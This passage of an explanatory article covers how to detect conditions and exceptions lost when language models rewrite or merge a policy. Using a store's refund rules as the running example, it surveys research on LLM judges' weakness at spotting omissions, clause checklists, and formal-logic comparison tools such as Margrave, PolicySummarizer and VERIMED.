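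Zhang and colleagues also describe a slower problem, which they call *brevity bias*. When models repeatedly improve a set of instructions, the instructions can drift toward short, general advice. In a software testing study they cite, the instructions kept converging on sentences like "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". The equivalent for the store would be "Follow the refund policy."

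Their system, ACE, stores the notes as separate items so that it doesn't have to rewrite them as a whole. Each item has an identifier and a count of how often it helped or did harm. One model does the task, another works out what to learn from the result, and a third writes a few new or revised items. Ordinary software then adds these to the notes and leaves the other items unchanged. To control the length, the software also removes items that mean nearly the same thing as another item.

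When the agent learned as it worked, it averaged 59.5% on AppWorld's measures with ACE, 51.9% with the older method of rewriting everything, and 42.4% with no notes. ACE also added a step for learning from results, so it's unclear how much of the gap between the two methods came from the separate items.

The main benefit for a policy is that each update puts fewer conditions at risk. Suppose the store updates its 20-condition policy five times, and a model rewrites only two conditions each time. If the model keeps each rewritten condition intact with probability 0.98, the chance that all 20 conditions remain intact is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, compared with 13% if it rewrites all 20 every time.

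This works only if software copies the other rules. The models in DELEGATE-52 could have used their tools to make small edits, but they often wrote out the whole file instead. ACE's software doesn't let the model do that.

Some of ACE's other features would suit a policy less well. Deleting similar items could remove a rule that only looks like a duplicate. ACE also depends on feedback, such as whether a program ran correctly. Without reliable feedback, it lowered accuracy on one financial task from 70.7% to 67.3%. Applying a refund policy produces little such feedback, because a wrongly approved refund goes through the same way as a correct one.

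Separate items can also conflict, for example if a new item raises the limit for loyal customers to $200 but Rule 1 still sets a $100 limit.

### Losses between stages of an insurance review

A document can also change as it passes from one worker or program to the next. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance company whose policy requires an underwriter (the person who decides whether to accept a risk) to review certain applications. Several AI agents prepare the file first.

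The original application contains five important facts: an unclear business classification, an unverified sprinkler certificate, a large earlier loss that is under investigation, a gap in previous coverage and a pending lawsuit. The file then goes through three more stages:

1. An agent adds outside data and drops the sprinkler certificate, because the new data includes a fire protection rating.
2. Another agent writes a risk profile. It omits the coverage gap and the lawsuit, which don't affect the price formula, and shortens the earlier loss to "$180K", without the words "under investigation".
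3. A third agent prepares the underwriter's file, in which only the unclear classification survives intact.

The underwriter reads the file carefully and accepts the application, although the full version called for further review. The $180,000 figure is correct, but an insurer treats a settled loss differently from one still under investigation.

Kurady and colleagues label this example an illustration and report no experiment behind it. The "drift" values they assign, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.07 for the three handoffs and 0.19 for the whole process, are also illustrative. Their table even shows the unclear classification disappearing at one stage and returning at the next, although no agent had gone back to the application.

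The argument doesn't depend on those numbers. Each check compares a summary only with the version just before it, so a series of small, acceptable losses can pass every check. Rule 1 could go through these versions:

- "Agents may refund some orders up to $100 without approval within 30 days."
- "Agents may refund some small, recent orders without approval."
- "Agents may refund some orders without approval."

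Each sentence follows from the one before, so each would pass a faithfulness test. But an agent couldn't tell from the last one which orders qualify.

There is evidence for a single step of this process. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models shorten about 600 company filings and earnings calls to roughly 4% of their length. In the filings, facts that help readers interpret the main results, such as caveats and comparisons, fell from 25% of the content to 9%. Two other models then judged whether each text was good or bad news for investors. Their judgment changed for 31.5% of the filings when they read the summary instead of the original, compared with 7% when they read the original again.

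Adding the missing context back to the summaries restored the original judgment in 37% of the cases where it had changed. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored it in 16% to 19%, so the kind of information mattered as well as the amount. Asking the summarizer to keep caveats and comparisons reduced the share of changed judgments from 31.5% to 21.2%. Lee and colleagues suggest that such losses could grow over several steps, but they tested only one step.

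Kurady and colleagues recommend keeping the original application and using it to make the decision again before the company commits. They acknowledge that this can cost nearly as much as doing the work without automation.

For a policy, an easier option is to start each rewrite from the original text and a list of the changes that the managers have approved since. If each rewrite has a 98% chance of keeping each of the 20 original conditions, the fifth version made this way has the same 67% chance as the first of containing them all. For this to work, the store has to keep the original, even after a shorter version has replaced it in daily use.

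## Checking the new text for omissions

The store can compare each new version against the original policy it has on file. Several kinds of software can help, but most are better at catching content that shouldn't be there than content that is missing.

### Comparing words and meanings

The simplest measures count shared words. Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, describe a memory system for AI agents that uses such a measure when it merges notes. It ignores very common words, then calculates:

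coverage = source words that also appear in the new text / all source words

Rule 1 has 15 words that count. Here is how two rewrites of it would score:

| Rewrite of Rule 1 | Words shared | Coverage | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Agents may refund an order without approval if it cost at most $100 and was delivered within 30 days." | 12 of 15 | 0.80 | The final-sale exception |
| "Agents can return a customer's money on their own authority if the purchase price was $100 or less, it arrived within 30 days and it was not final sale." | 7 of 15 | 0.47 | Nothing |

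The rewrite with the omission scores much higher. The system ignores common words from a standard list that includes "not", "if", "and" and "or", so deleting a "not" or replacing "or" with "and" would not change the score.

Embedding similarity handles synonyms better. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. But two rules about the same subject can have similar lists and still disagree, a weakness that Ayon and colleagues' coverage estimates share. To find outdated notes, Anand and colleagues' system therefore uses similarity only to find pairs on the same topic, and a separate program looks for signs of contradiction.

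A question-and-answer check involves writing questions about one text, answering them from the other and comparing the answers. It can detect a loss only if the loss changes the answer to one of the questions. For example, dropping the final-sale exception changes the answer to "May an agent refund a $40 final-sale jacket without approval?" but not to "What is the price limit for refunds without approval?"

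Entailment scorers such as AlignScore come closest to testing what a rule means, but the result depends on the direction of the test.

### Why direction matters

A coverage test finds omissions by checking whether the source's content appears in the rewrite. A faithfulness test checks the rewrite's content against the source, so it finds unsupported additions instead. A question-and-answer check needs questions drawn from the source to find omissions.

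How the checker divides the source into statements also matters:

| Rewrite | Does Rule 1 support it? | Does it support Rule 1's permission? | Does it support "Final-sale orders do not qualify"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 plus "Agents must record every refund" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Agents may refund some orders without approval" | Yes | No | No |
| Rule 1 without its final-sale exception | No | Yes | No |

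Dropping the exception widens the permission, so the new rule still permits every refund that Rule 1 permits. A checker that treats the permission as one statement can therefore find full support for it in the rewrite and miss the lost exception. The same can happen when a duty loses a condition, because the duty still requires everything it required before. To find these losses, the checker has to test each condition and exception separately.

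### Deleted lines are harder to find than added ones

An LLM judge can consider wording, logic and context together, but language models are particularly weak at noticing missing text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models two copies of a document, one complete and one with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which falls when a model overlooks a missing line or lists a line that is still there.

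The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning, averaged 71.2 out of 100. No model scored above 40 on the pull requests. A simple file-comparison program could do the whole task without error, so the store should use one instead of a model to check any rules that a rewriter was supposed to copy unchanged.

Models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead, three models scored nearly 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the pull requests. Lines from a novel stand out in a pull request, so this comparison may exaggerate the difference.

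The researchers suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate each part of a text to the others. A deleted line leaves nothing for the model to attend to. To test this, they marked each gap with the words "missing line". The table shows F1 scores for finding deleted lines.

| Model | Poems | Poems, gaps marked | Pull requests | Pull requests, gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
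| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 87.4 | 35.7 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 | 50.4 | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 60.7 | 29.0 | 46.8 |

The marker raised scores by an average of 41.9% across all three kinds of document. This fits the researchers' explanation, although the marker also showed the models where to look. Marking the gaps isn't a practical remedy, because anyone who could do so would already have found the omissions.

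Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. A policy that has lost a single exception may therefore be harder to check than one that has lost a whole page.

The leaderboard on the AbsenceBench page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, covers only the original 14 models, but other researchers have tested later ones. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing AI tests so that others can repeat them, reports that Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers. On pull requests it scored either 44.7 or 23.4, depending on how the researchers generated the test code, so its scores are only loosely comparable with the original ones.

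In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku on commercial contracts, pull requests and math solutions. The inserted lines imitated each document's style, but all three models still found nearly every insertion in the pull requests. Their scores for deletions were far from perfect. Stray spaces inside words, which scanning can leave in a PDF, made deletions in contracts even harder to find. The store should therefore clean up a scanned policy before asking a model to check it.

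These models are all older than the current generation, which may do better.

### The clinical-note study

AbsenceBench is easier than a real review in one respect, because the lines that remain are exact copies, while a summary rewords nearly everything. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham et al., 2026) studies this harder case using AI scribes, which turn recorded medical consultations into notes. In three published audits it cites, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors.

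#### Building notes with a known omission

To test a judge, the researchers needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. Two public collections pair practice consultations with notes written by clinicians, but an audit of 98 of these notes found that every one differed from its transcript in some important way. The researchers therefore built their own answer key:

1. A model lists the facts in a transcript without seeing any note.
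2. Three model critics check the list for unsupported or trivial items and for information from outside the transcript.
3. The researchers use the list to repair the existing note, which becomes the "clean" version.
4. They make a flawed copy by removing one fact, or by adding or altering one. Models from different families then verify each removal.

On a separate set of consultations, the first step recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down. Removing a fact was harder. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared more than once, and only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed verification.

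This produced 500 pairs of notes, and the main evaluation used 495 of them. In 202 pairs, the flawed note contained added or altered content. In the other 293, it had an omission. Of those 293 flawed notes, 150 kept no trace of the missing fact, 86 kept a fragment, and 57 still stated it in full elsewhere.

#### Ordinary judges

Fox and colleagues built eight judges by combining three choices. Some judges checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether the note was complete. Some answered yes or no, and others gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers took a single answer from some judges and combined eight answers from the others.

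They first measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below its clean version, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.50. The eight judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

In normal use there is no clean version to compare with, so a judge has to assess each note on its own. The best yes-or-no judge flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of the clean ones. The judges that gave scores flagged fewer clean notes but missed nearly all the omissions.

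Several other remedies failed too:

- **Changing the wording.** One judge's prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting it did not help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but the judge flagged 12.1% of clean notes with any of the three wordings. The researchers considered a judge usable only if that figure was 10% or less.
- **Optimizing the prompt.** Software that rewrites prompts automatically found versions that did better on the notes used to select them. The gains disappeared on new consultations.
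- **Allowing more reasoning.** This raised one judge's paired score for omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. Scores for added and altered content rose as well, so the gap did not close.

#### Listing the facts first

Detection improved when separate steps replaced the open question to the judge, "Is anything missing?" First, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes weak items and grades how serious losing each remaining fact would be. A model then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

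The other version does this in one request, in which the model lists the facts, checks each one and scores the note. The system flags any note that scores below 10. The prompt came from the automatic optimizer and looked useless at first because the optimizer tested its prompts without letting the model reason. The model could carry out the instructions once it was allowed to reason.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged |
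|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge, yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Best ordinary judge, score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List and check, separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check, one request | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single request caught more omissions than the separate steps and cost about 5 cents per note instead of 45. But it returned only a score, while the separate steps identified the missing fact, which a person can check quickly.

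The list alone explained only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired result rose from 0.57 to 0.63. When they asked for a verdict on each fact in a similar list, the result rose to 0.79.

Averaging those verdicts made omissions much harder to detect. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. On a smaller set of notes, the rule "flag the note if any critical fact is absent" caught 20.6% of omissions while flagging 2.1% of clean notes. With the same verdicts and the same rate of false alarms, a cutoff on the average caught 7.6%.

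#### Facts that survive elsewhere

Neither version reliably detected an omission when the note still stated the missing fact elsewhere. Of the 57 such notes, the separate steps flagged none and the single request flagged four. The remaining statement was usually under a different heading. For example, a finding might be missing from the examination section but still appear in the diagnosis, so a reader who looks only at the examination section would miss it.

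#### Limits of the study

The rates in the table do not apply directly to real notes. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the separate steps flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those without one. The single request flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. After the researchers chose a new cutoff for the single request, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others.

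Checking for omissions also doesn't replace checking for added or altered content. The coverage score from the separate steps was worse at detecting such content than all eight ordinary judges.

Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, and one of the authors was the only doctor to review the judges' output. Most results also come from one family of judge models, though the gap between additions and omissions reappeared with a second family.

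### Would the result hold for rules?

The weakness also appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models review lists of acceptable answers that contained planted errors. The models detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Their detection rate for missing answers was only 9 percentage points above their false-alarm rate on correct lists, a difference that could be due to chance.

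A policy should be easier to check than a consultation in some ways. Its source is a set of written rules, so a model doesn't have to pick the important facts out of a conversation. The standard for completeness is also clearer. A good clinical note leaves out much of what the patient said, which causes false alarms. When Fox and colleagues widened their rule from critical facts to moderately important ones, detection rose to 59.0%, but the system flagged 35.7% of clean notes. If the store's new policy must include every condition, a report of a missing one is useful even if the condition is minor.

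Rules are harder to check in other ways. The clinical test removed one fact at a time, and most of those facts made sense alone. The parts of a rule depend on one another, so a merge can keep them all but attach them to the wrong rules. Rules also rely more on definitions and exceptions in other sections, which makes them similar to the restated facts that both methods failed on.

Using a human reviewer instead of a model doesn't solve the problem either. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors. They caught omissions about as often as false statements, whereas the models had more trouble with omissions. A checklist could help both human and model reviewers.

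### A clause checklist

The same approach can work for rules:

1. **Number the source.** Before looking at the rewrite, list every condition, exception and modality, along with qualifiers such as "without approval", definitions and priorities. Keep each item tied to its rule.
2. **Look for each item.** Find the words in the rewrite that express it, and quote them. Mark the item as kept, changed or missing.
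3. **Record where it is.** If the item appears in a different section, decide whether a reader of the main rule would find it. A cross-reference may be enough.
4. **Reverse the direction.** Number the statements in the rewrite and look for support for each in the source.
5. **Review every failure.** Do not average the results.

Here is the second step applied to the merged sentence "Agents may refund orders up to $100 within 30 days, or 14 days for EU customers."

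| Item | Source | Words in the rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | May | "may" | Kept |
| 1b | Without approval | None | Missing |
| 1c | Cost at most $100 | "up to $100" | Kept |
| 1d | Delivered within 30 days | "within 30 days, or 14 days for EU customers" | Changed: no mention of delivery, and a shorter limit for EU customers |
| 1e | Not final sale | None | Missing |
| 2a | Must | "may" | Changed: a duty became a permission |
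| 2b | Any order | "orders up to $100" | Changed: new price limit |
| 2c | EU customer | "EU customers" | Kept |
| 2d | Returned within 14 days | "14 days" | Changed: no mention of a return |

Only three of the nine items survived intact. A search for "$100", "30 days", "14 days" and "EU" would have found all four.

Item 2b is easy to leave off the list because only the word "any" in Rule 2 shows that there is no price limit. The reverse check gives a second chance to catch the change, because the rewrite implies a $100 limit on EU customers' refunds that nothing in Rule 2 supports.

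A model can do much of this checking if it gets one item at a time and has to answer "kept", "changed" or "missing". Each question should name the rule and, where possible, describe a case. For example, "Under the new policy, does a $40 final-sale order need a manager's approval?" tests whether the exception still applies. "Does the new policy mention final sale?" is too weak to test that.

More checks also mean more chances for a false alarm. If each check wrongly reports a problem 1% of the time, independently of the others, a policy with 40 items will trigger at least one false alarm about a third of the time. The quotations make these alarms quick to review, because a person can compare two short passages in a few seconds.

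### Certifying a merge before accepting it

Anand and colleagues' memory system makes similar checks before it replaces several notes with one. The merged note has to pass three tests:

- **Judges:** A small language model compares the merged note with the originals under three different prompts. One asks whether every fact is recoverable, another has the model work through the facts as a checklist, and the third tells it to search hard for a lost detail. At least two of the three answers must be "lossless", and an unclear answer counts as a rejection.
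- **Shared words:** The merged note must contain at least 45% of the words that count in the originals.
- **Length:** It must be no longer than 90% of the originals combined.

The system keeps the original notes in an archive, so it can undo a merge later.

The researchers compared 100 merges that passed these tests with 100 made without them. They used a different model, Mistral 7B, to check for lost information. They also took 1,120 questions that could be answered from the original notes and counted how many could not be answered from the merged notes.

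| | With the three tests | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Merges that lost information, according to the auditor | 0 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Questions that became unanswerable | 3 of 1,120 | 24 of 1,120 |
| Reduction in the size of the memory | 1.42% | 1.55% |

The tests prevented most of the measured losses and barely reduced compression, though there was little compression to begin with. Deleting whole notes was much riskier. The auditor found losses in 83.9% of deletions under one method and 63.6% under another, so the researchers excluded deletion from the main system.

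Even with a perfect auditor, a result of 0 in 100 would be compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 3%. The auditor here was a single small language model that gave one overall verdict on each merge, the kind of judgment that worked poorly in the clinical-note study. The lost questions are better evidence because they test specific content.

The tests for length and shared words could also reject a complete merge and accept one that omits part of the policy. The complete merge of Rules 1 and 2 given earlier has 37 words, while the two original rules have 36, so the length test would reject it. Without "unless it was final sale", the merge has 32 words, or 89% of the originals, and passes. It also easily passes the test for shared words, with 84%.

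Only the judges could stop that version, and if just one of the three detected the missing exception, the other two would outvote it. Anand and colleagues require a unanimous vote before the system replaces a note that has often helped to answer questions. The store could require a unanimous vote to replace any rule, and drop the length limit.

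## Comparing the two versions in formal logic

A solver can search every possible case for differences between the original and the rewrite, whereas a clause checklist works only if a person or model finds each difference. Someone first translates both versions into logical formulas that share one list of variables. The solver then looks for a case that one version allows and the other forbids, such as refunding a $40 final-sale jacket without approval.

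### Two questions for the solver

The comparison takes two queries:

- **Old and not new:** Is there a case that the original allows and the rewrite forbids?
- **New and not old:** Is there a case that the rewrite allows and the original forbids?

| Old and not new | New and not old | The rewrite is |
|---|---|---|
| No such case | No such case | Equivalent |
| Case found | No such case | Stronger |
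| No such case | Case found | Weaker |
| Case found | Case found | Incomparable |

An incomparable rewrite is stronger in some cases and weaker in others. For example, the merged refund sentence shortened Rule 1's time limit for EU customers but dropped its final-sale exception. Running only one of the two queries would reveal only one of these changes.

A good merge should be compared with all its sources together, because a common refinement is usually stronger than any single source.

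### The calculation for Rule 1

Three yes-or-no variables can describe an order:

- C: it cost at most $100
- D: it was delivered within 30 days
- F: it was final sale

Suppose the store forbids every refund without approval that its rules don't allow. Rule 1 then allows such a refund when C & D & !F is true, where "&" means "and" and "!" means "not". The summary without the exception allows it when C & D is true. Three variables have eight combinations:

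| Cost within limit | Delivered in time | Final sale | Combinations | Rule 1 | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | Allows | Allows |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Forbids | Allows |
| Yes | No | Either | 2 | Forbids | Forbids |
| No | Either | Either | 4 | Forbids | Forbids |

Rule 1 allows one combination of C, D and F, and the summary allows two. The first query, (C & D & !F) & !(C & D), has no solution because C & D would have to be both true and false. The second, (C & D) & !(C & D & !F), simplifies to C & D & F, so the solver returns a cheap, recent, final-sale order. The summary is weaker than Rule 1, and the returned order shows that the final-sale exception is missing.

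The *Jaccard similarity* of two rules is the number of combinations that both allow, divided by the number that at least one allows. Here it is 1/2.

### Counting combinations and counting orders

The error rate of agents using the summary would depend on how many cheap, recent orders were final sale, so a similarity of 1/2 doesn't mean they would get half their orders wrong. If 2 of every 100 cheap, recent orders were final sale, the agents would get 2% of those orders wrong. During a clearance sale, they might get most of them wrong.

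The score also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose the list replaces F with a product category that has ten possible values, one of which is "final sale". Rule 1 then allows nine combinations and the summary allows ten, so the similarity rises to 0.9, although neither text has changed.

The problem is clearer with duties, whose formulas need a variable for what the agent does. Rule 2 becomes "if an EU customer returned the order within 14 days, the agent refunds it", which forbids only one of eight combinations, the one where an EU customer returned the order in time and the agent doesn't refund it. A rewrite that changes "must" to "may" allows all eight, so the similarity is 7/8. By this measure, losing the whole duty looks less serious than losing Rule 1's exception. The case that the solver returns is a better guide to the harm than the score.

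### Change-impact analysis

Programs compared policies this way long before language models could write them. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes a hypothetical company that finds sensitive information on its public website. An administrator changes the access policy and the information disappears, but nobody knows what else the edit changed. The paper's program, Margrave, identifies the other changes by comparing the two versions. This *change-impact analysis* works even if nobody has written down what the policy is supposed to achieve.

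In the main example, a university policy lets faculty assign grades. A careless edit adds teaching assistants with the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight changes that grant access. Four of them involve external grades, for which faculty are supposed to have final responsibility. A careful reader would notice the mistake. After a correction, the list contains only changes involving internal grades.

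A later edit lets relatives of faculty take classes and receive grades. Some changes on the new list involve people who are also faculty, which could remind the policy's author that two professors may be married to each other.

Fisler and colleagues also applied Margrave to a conference management program's policy, which had 50 yes-or-no variables and therefore about a quadrillion combinations. Once Margrave had converted two versions of the policy into diagrams, it compared them in 2 milliseconds on a computer from the early 2000s.

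Margrave does not treat new permissions as worse than new prohibitions, because an edit may be meant to publish something. A person has to decide which changes were intended. Checking a rewrite is simpler, since a faithful rewrite should produce an empty list of changes.

*The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, the software's manual by Nelson, Barratt and colleagues, joins the two queries with "or" to find every disagreement between two versions. It also warns that denying a request is different from failing to permit it, which is why the calculation for Rule 1 needed a default.

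The cases a comparison finds can be reused as tests. In *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis*, Martin and Xie (2007) use them as test requests for policies. The store could keep the final-sale order as a test for every later version of Rule 1.

### PolicySummarizer

In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) ran both queries on policies that control access to cloud storage and other services. They compared original policies with 546 altered copies.

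| Altered copy, compared with the original | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Weaker (allows more requests) | 302 |
| Stronger (allows fewer) | 48 |
| Incomparable | 44 |
| Equivalent | 126 |
| No answer before the time limit | 26 |

Nearly a quarter of the edited copies were still equivalent to their originals. People find this equivalence hard to see. When 41 participants compared two equivalent policies that were written differently, only 16 recognized from the code that no access had been removed. That number rose to 38 when they were given a description of the differences from the researchers' tool, PolicySummarizer. Everyone read the code first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

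PolicySummarizer describes what a policy allows in four steps:

1. Software works out exactly which resources, such as file paths, the policy allows, and writes them as a pattern.
2. A language model simplifies the pattern.
3. Software calculates the Jaccard similarity between the exact and simplified patterns.
4. If the similarity reaches a threshold that the user has chosen, the tool shows the simplified pattern. Otherwise, it shows the exact one.

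In one example, the exact pattern had more than 4,000 characters. The simplified one fit on a single line, covered songs in one folder and lyrics in another, and had a similarity of 1.

Across 746 policies from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the average similarity between the simplified and exact patterns was 0.93, counting the best of five attempts for each policy. Few policies scored near that average. The two patterns matched for 689 policies and had little or no overlap for 34. The threshold protects users from those 34 simplified patterns.

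Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1 when mistakes would be serious. At that setting, the tool would have shown the exact pattern for the other 57 policies. A threshold of 0.9 would accept the summary of Rule 1 that omits its exception if the variable list had ten product categories.

Long strings of gibberish can also dominate the similarity score, even if no real file has such a name. A path can be any length, so the software counts only paths up to a limit, which was 100 characters for the Amazon policies. Because there are about 95 printable characters, there are about 95 times as many possible strings of 100 characters as of 99.

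PolicySummarizer's safeguard works because the policy and the simplified pattern are both already formal. A refund policy in English must first be translated into formal logic, and the same paper shows how translation can fail. The researchers had models explain 587 policies in English, then rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. When the reasoning models explained the rebuilt policies, their explanations were on average 91% to 96% similar to the first ones. But the rebuilt policies were equivalent to the originals in only 36% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. For models without extended reasoning, equivalence ranged from 15% to 46%. Comparing only the explanations would have missed many of these errors.

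### VERIMED

In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) used their system, VERIMED, to translate 64 safety requirements from English into logical formulas. The requirements were for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the formulas using a fixed list of 85 variables for the machine's states and measurements. Every prompt included the list, so the solver could examine all the formulas together.

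#### Four audits

The first checks look for problems within one set of requirements.

| Audit | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Can all the requirements hold at once? | Yes |
| Vacuousness | Can the requirement's condition ever occur? | Yes, for all 39 with conditions |
| Violatability | Is it possible to break the requirement? | Yes, for all 64 |
| Redundancy | Do the other requirements already enforce it? | Yes, for 2 of 64 |

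One of the two redundant requirements is that the machine must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in a vein falls below its lower limit. Another requirement is that the pressure must always be at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If the second requirement holds, the first never applies, so the solver classifies the first as redundant.

Deleting that requirement could be dangerous, because it says what to do if the pressure falls too low anyway. The other redundant requirement also says how to respond to a measurement that a separate requirement forbids. The store would have the same problem if one rule banned refunds on gift cards and another required agents to report any such refund. Hall and Eiers treat redundancy as a reason for an engineer to review a requirement, not as permission to remove it.

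#### Disagreement between translations

To find ambiguity, VERIMED translates each requirement five times and compares every pair of formulas with the two queries. For 12 of the 64 requirements, the translations disagreed. In one case, one limit applied to flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another to "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200 mL/min. The solver returned that value as the point of disagreement.

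VERIMED then had the model rewrite the 12 requirements until their translations agreed, which worked for all of them. But some rewrites changed the requirement. In one original, a pump delivers an anti-clotting drug "at the set rate or set volume". The rewrite mentions only the set rate and adds that the patient must be connected, so the translations now agree on a different rule. VERIMED shows the new wording to the user, who has to compare it with the original to catch such changes.

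The 12 disagreements also matter when comparing an original with its rewrite, because if one sentence can produce two different formulas, the solver may report a difference even when the rewrite didn't change the meaning. The store can reduce these false alarms by translating the original several times and settling any disagreements before comparing it with the rewrite.

#### Round trips and planted faults

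VERIMED also ran a round-trip test, translating its formulas into English and then back into formulas. For the hemodialysis machine, all 64 new formulas were equivalent to the originals. For a second specification, which describes a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief, 135 of 144 were equivalent, and one round of repair fixed the other nine. Common errors included lost "otherwise" branches and lost constraints from tables.

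Hall and Eiers then planted 256 faults in the requirements, based on reports of real problems with hemodialysis machines. The solver detected 249 of them by comparing each altered requirement with the original.

| Planted fault | Detected |
|---|---|
| Suppressing the trigger for an alarm | 64 of 64 |
| Removing a condition on a change of mode | 63 of 64 |
| Changing a value | 62 of 64 |
| Breaking a limit | 60 of 64 |

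The second row most closely resembles a summary that drops a condition. In a separate test, the researchers wrote one fault into the English text of each of the 64 requirements and had the model translate the altered text. The comparison detected 63 of these faults. All 64 altered sets were still consistent, including one that reversed the machine's required response when the dialysis fluid was too cold, so a search for contradictions would have found none of the faults.

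#### Returning a concrete case

The cases a solver finds can also help a model correct itself. Hall and Eiers asked a model 65 questions about what the hemodialysis machine must do in a given situation and allowed up to five corrections.

| Feedback after a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A message that the answer was rejected | 58.5% |
| The requirements it violated | 80.0% |
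| Those requirements and a concrete counterexample | 98.5% |

The same solver provided the feedback and graded the answers, so accuracy here means agreement with the formulas. The study didn't test rewriting, but the result suggests it would help to tell a model "your summary lets agents refund a $40 final-sale jacket" instead of only "you omitted part of Rule 1".

Hall and Eiers caution that their tests measure faithfulness only indirectly, and that both specifications concern similar medical devices.

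### When the translation drops the same condition

Suppose a model translates Rule 1 as C & D, leaving out the final-sale exception. The summary also omits the exception, so it too becomes C & D. The solver correctly reports that the formulas are equivalent, so the store wrongly concludes that the summary is complete.

A round trip is unlikely to catch this. The English version of C & D has no exception either, so translating it back into logic gives C & D again. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) acknowledge this weakness in their method, which VERIMED's round-trip test follows.

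They tested the method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and area of law. After a model located and repaired the faulty step, 79% to 86% passed. When Claude located the errors in GPT's translations, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules passed.

Passing suggested that a formula was faithful to its rule but did not guarantee it. For about 16% of the rules that passed, a program that tests entailment still classified the original and the back-translation as contradictory or unrelated. That program is unreliable on legal text, so one of the researchers also compared 25 formulas with their original rules without knowing which had passed. One of the 14 that had passed had a minor error, as did three of the 11 that had failed. The other eight that had failed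 were faithful, so most of the failures in this small sample were false alarms.

No repair method worked on 26 of the rules. Amrollahi and colleagues found four recurring difficulties:

- The variable list lacked a concept that the rule needed.
- The rule combined several conditions with "and" and "or".
- It had an exception, which the back-translation restated as a positive rule and the next translation then reversed.
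- It had a numerical limit that depended on something else, and the translation dropped the dependency.

Refund policies contain all of these. A limit of 14 days for EU customers and 30 days for everyone else is an example of the last kind.

#### Checking the translation against the source

A more direct test compares each formal rule with the sentence it came from. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) does this for access-control rules. Its system writes each extracted rule in English and asks a language model whether the source sentence states it. The system also runs a few simple checks, without a model, for other signs of a misreading. Of 714 sentences, it sent 10.5% to a person for review, including 26 of the 31 sentences with errors.

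Checks on structure alone are much weaker. In the team's earlier work on Text2NGAC, such checks caught only 9.2% of planted errors that gave someone too much access. A rule that gives access to a patient's whole record instead of one identification number is still well formed, so a structural check accepts it.

The model that writes the English version should not see the source, because it might copy the final-sale exception from there even though the formula lacks it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that prevents this by giving the model only the formal rule and its clause number. The system also numbers the source's requirements so that a separate coverage check can find any that never became a formal rule.

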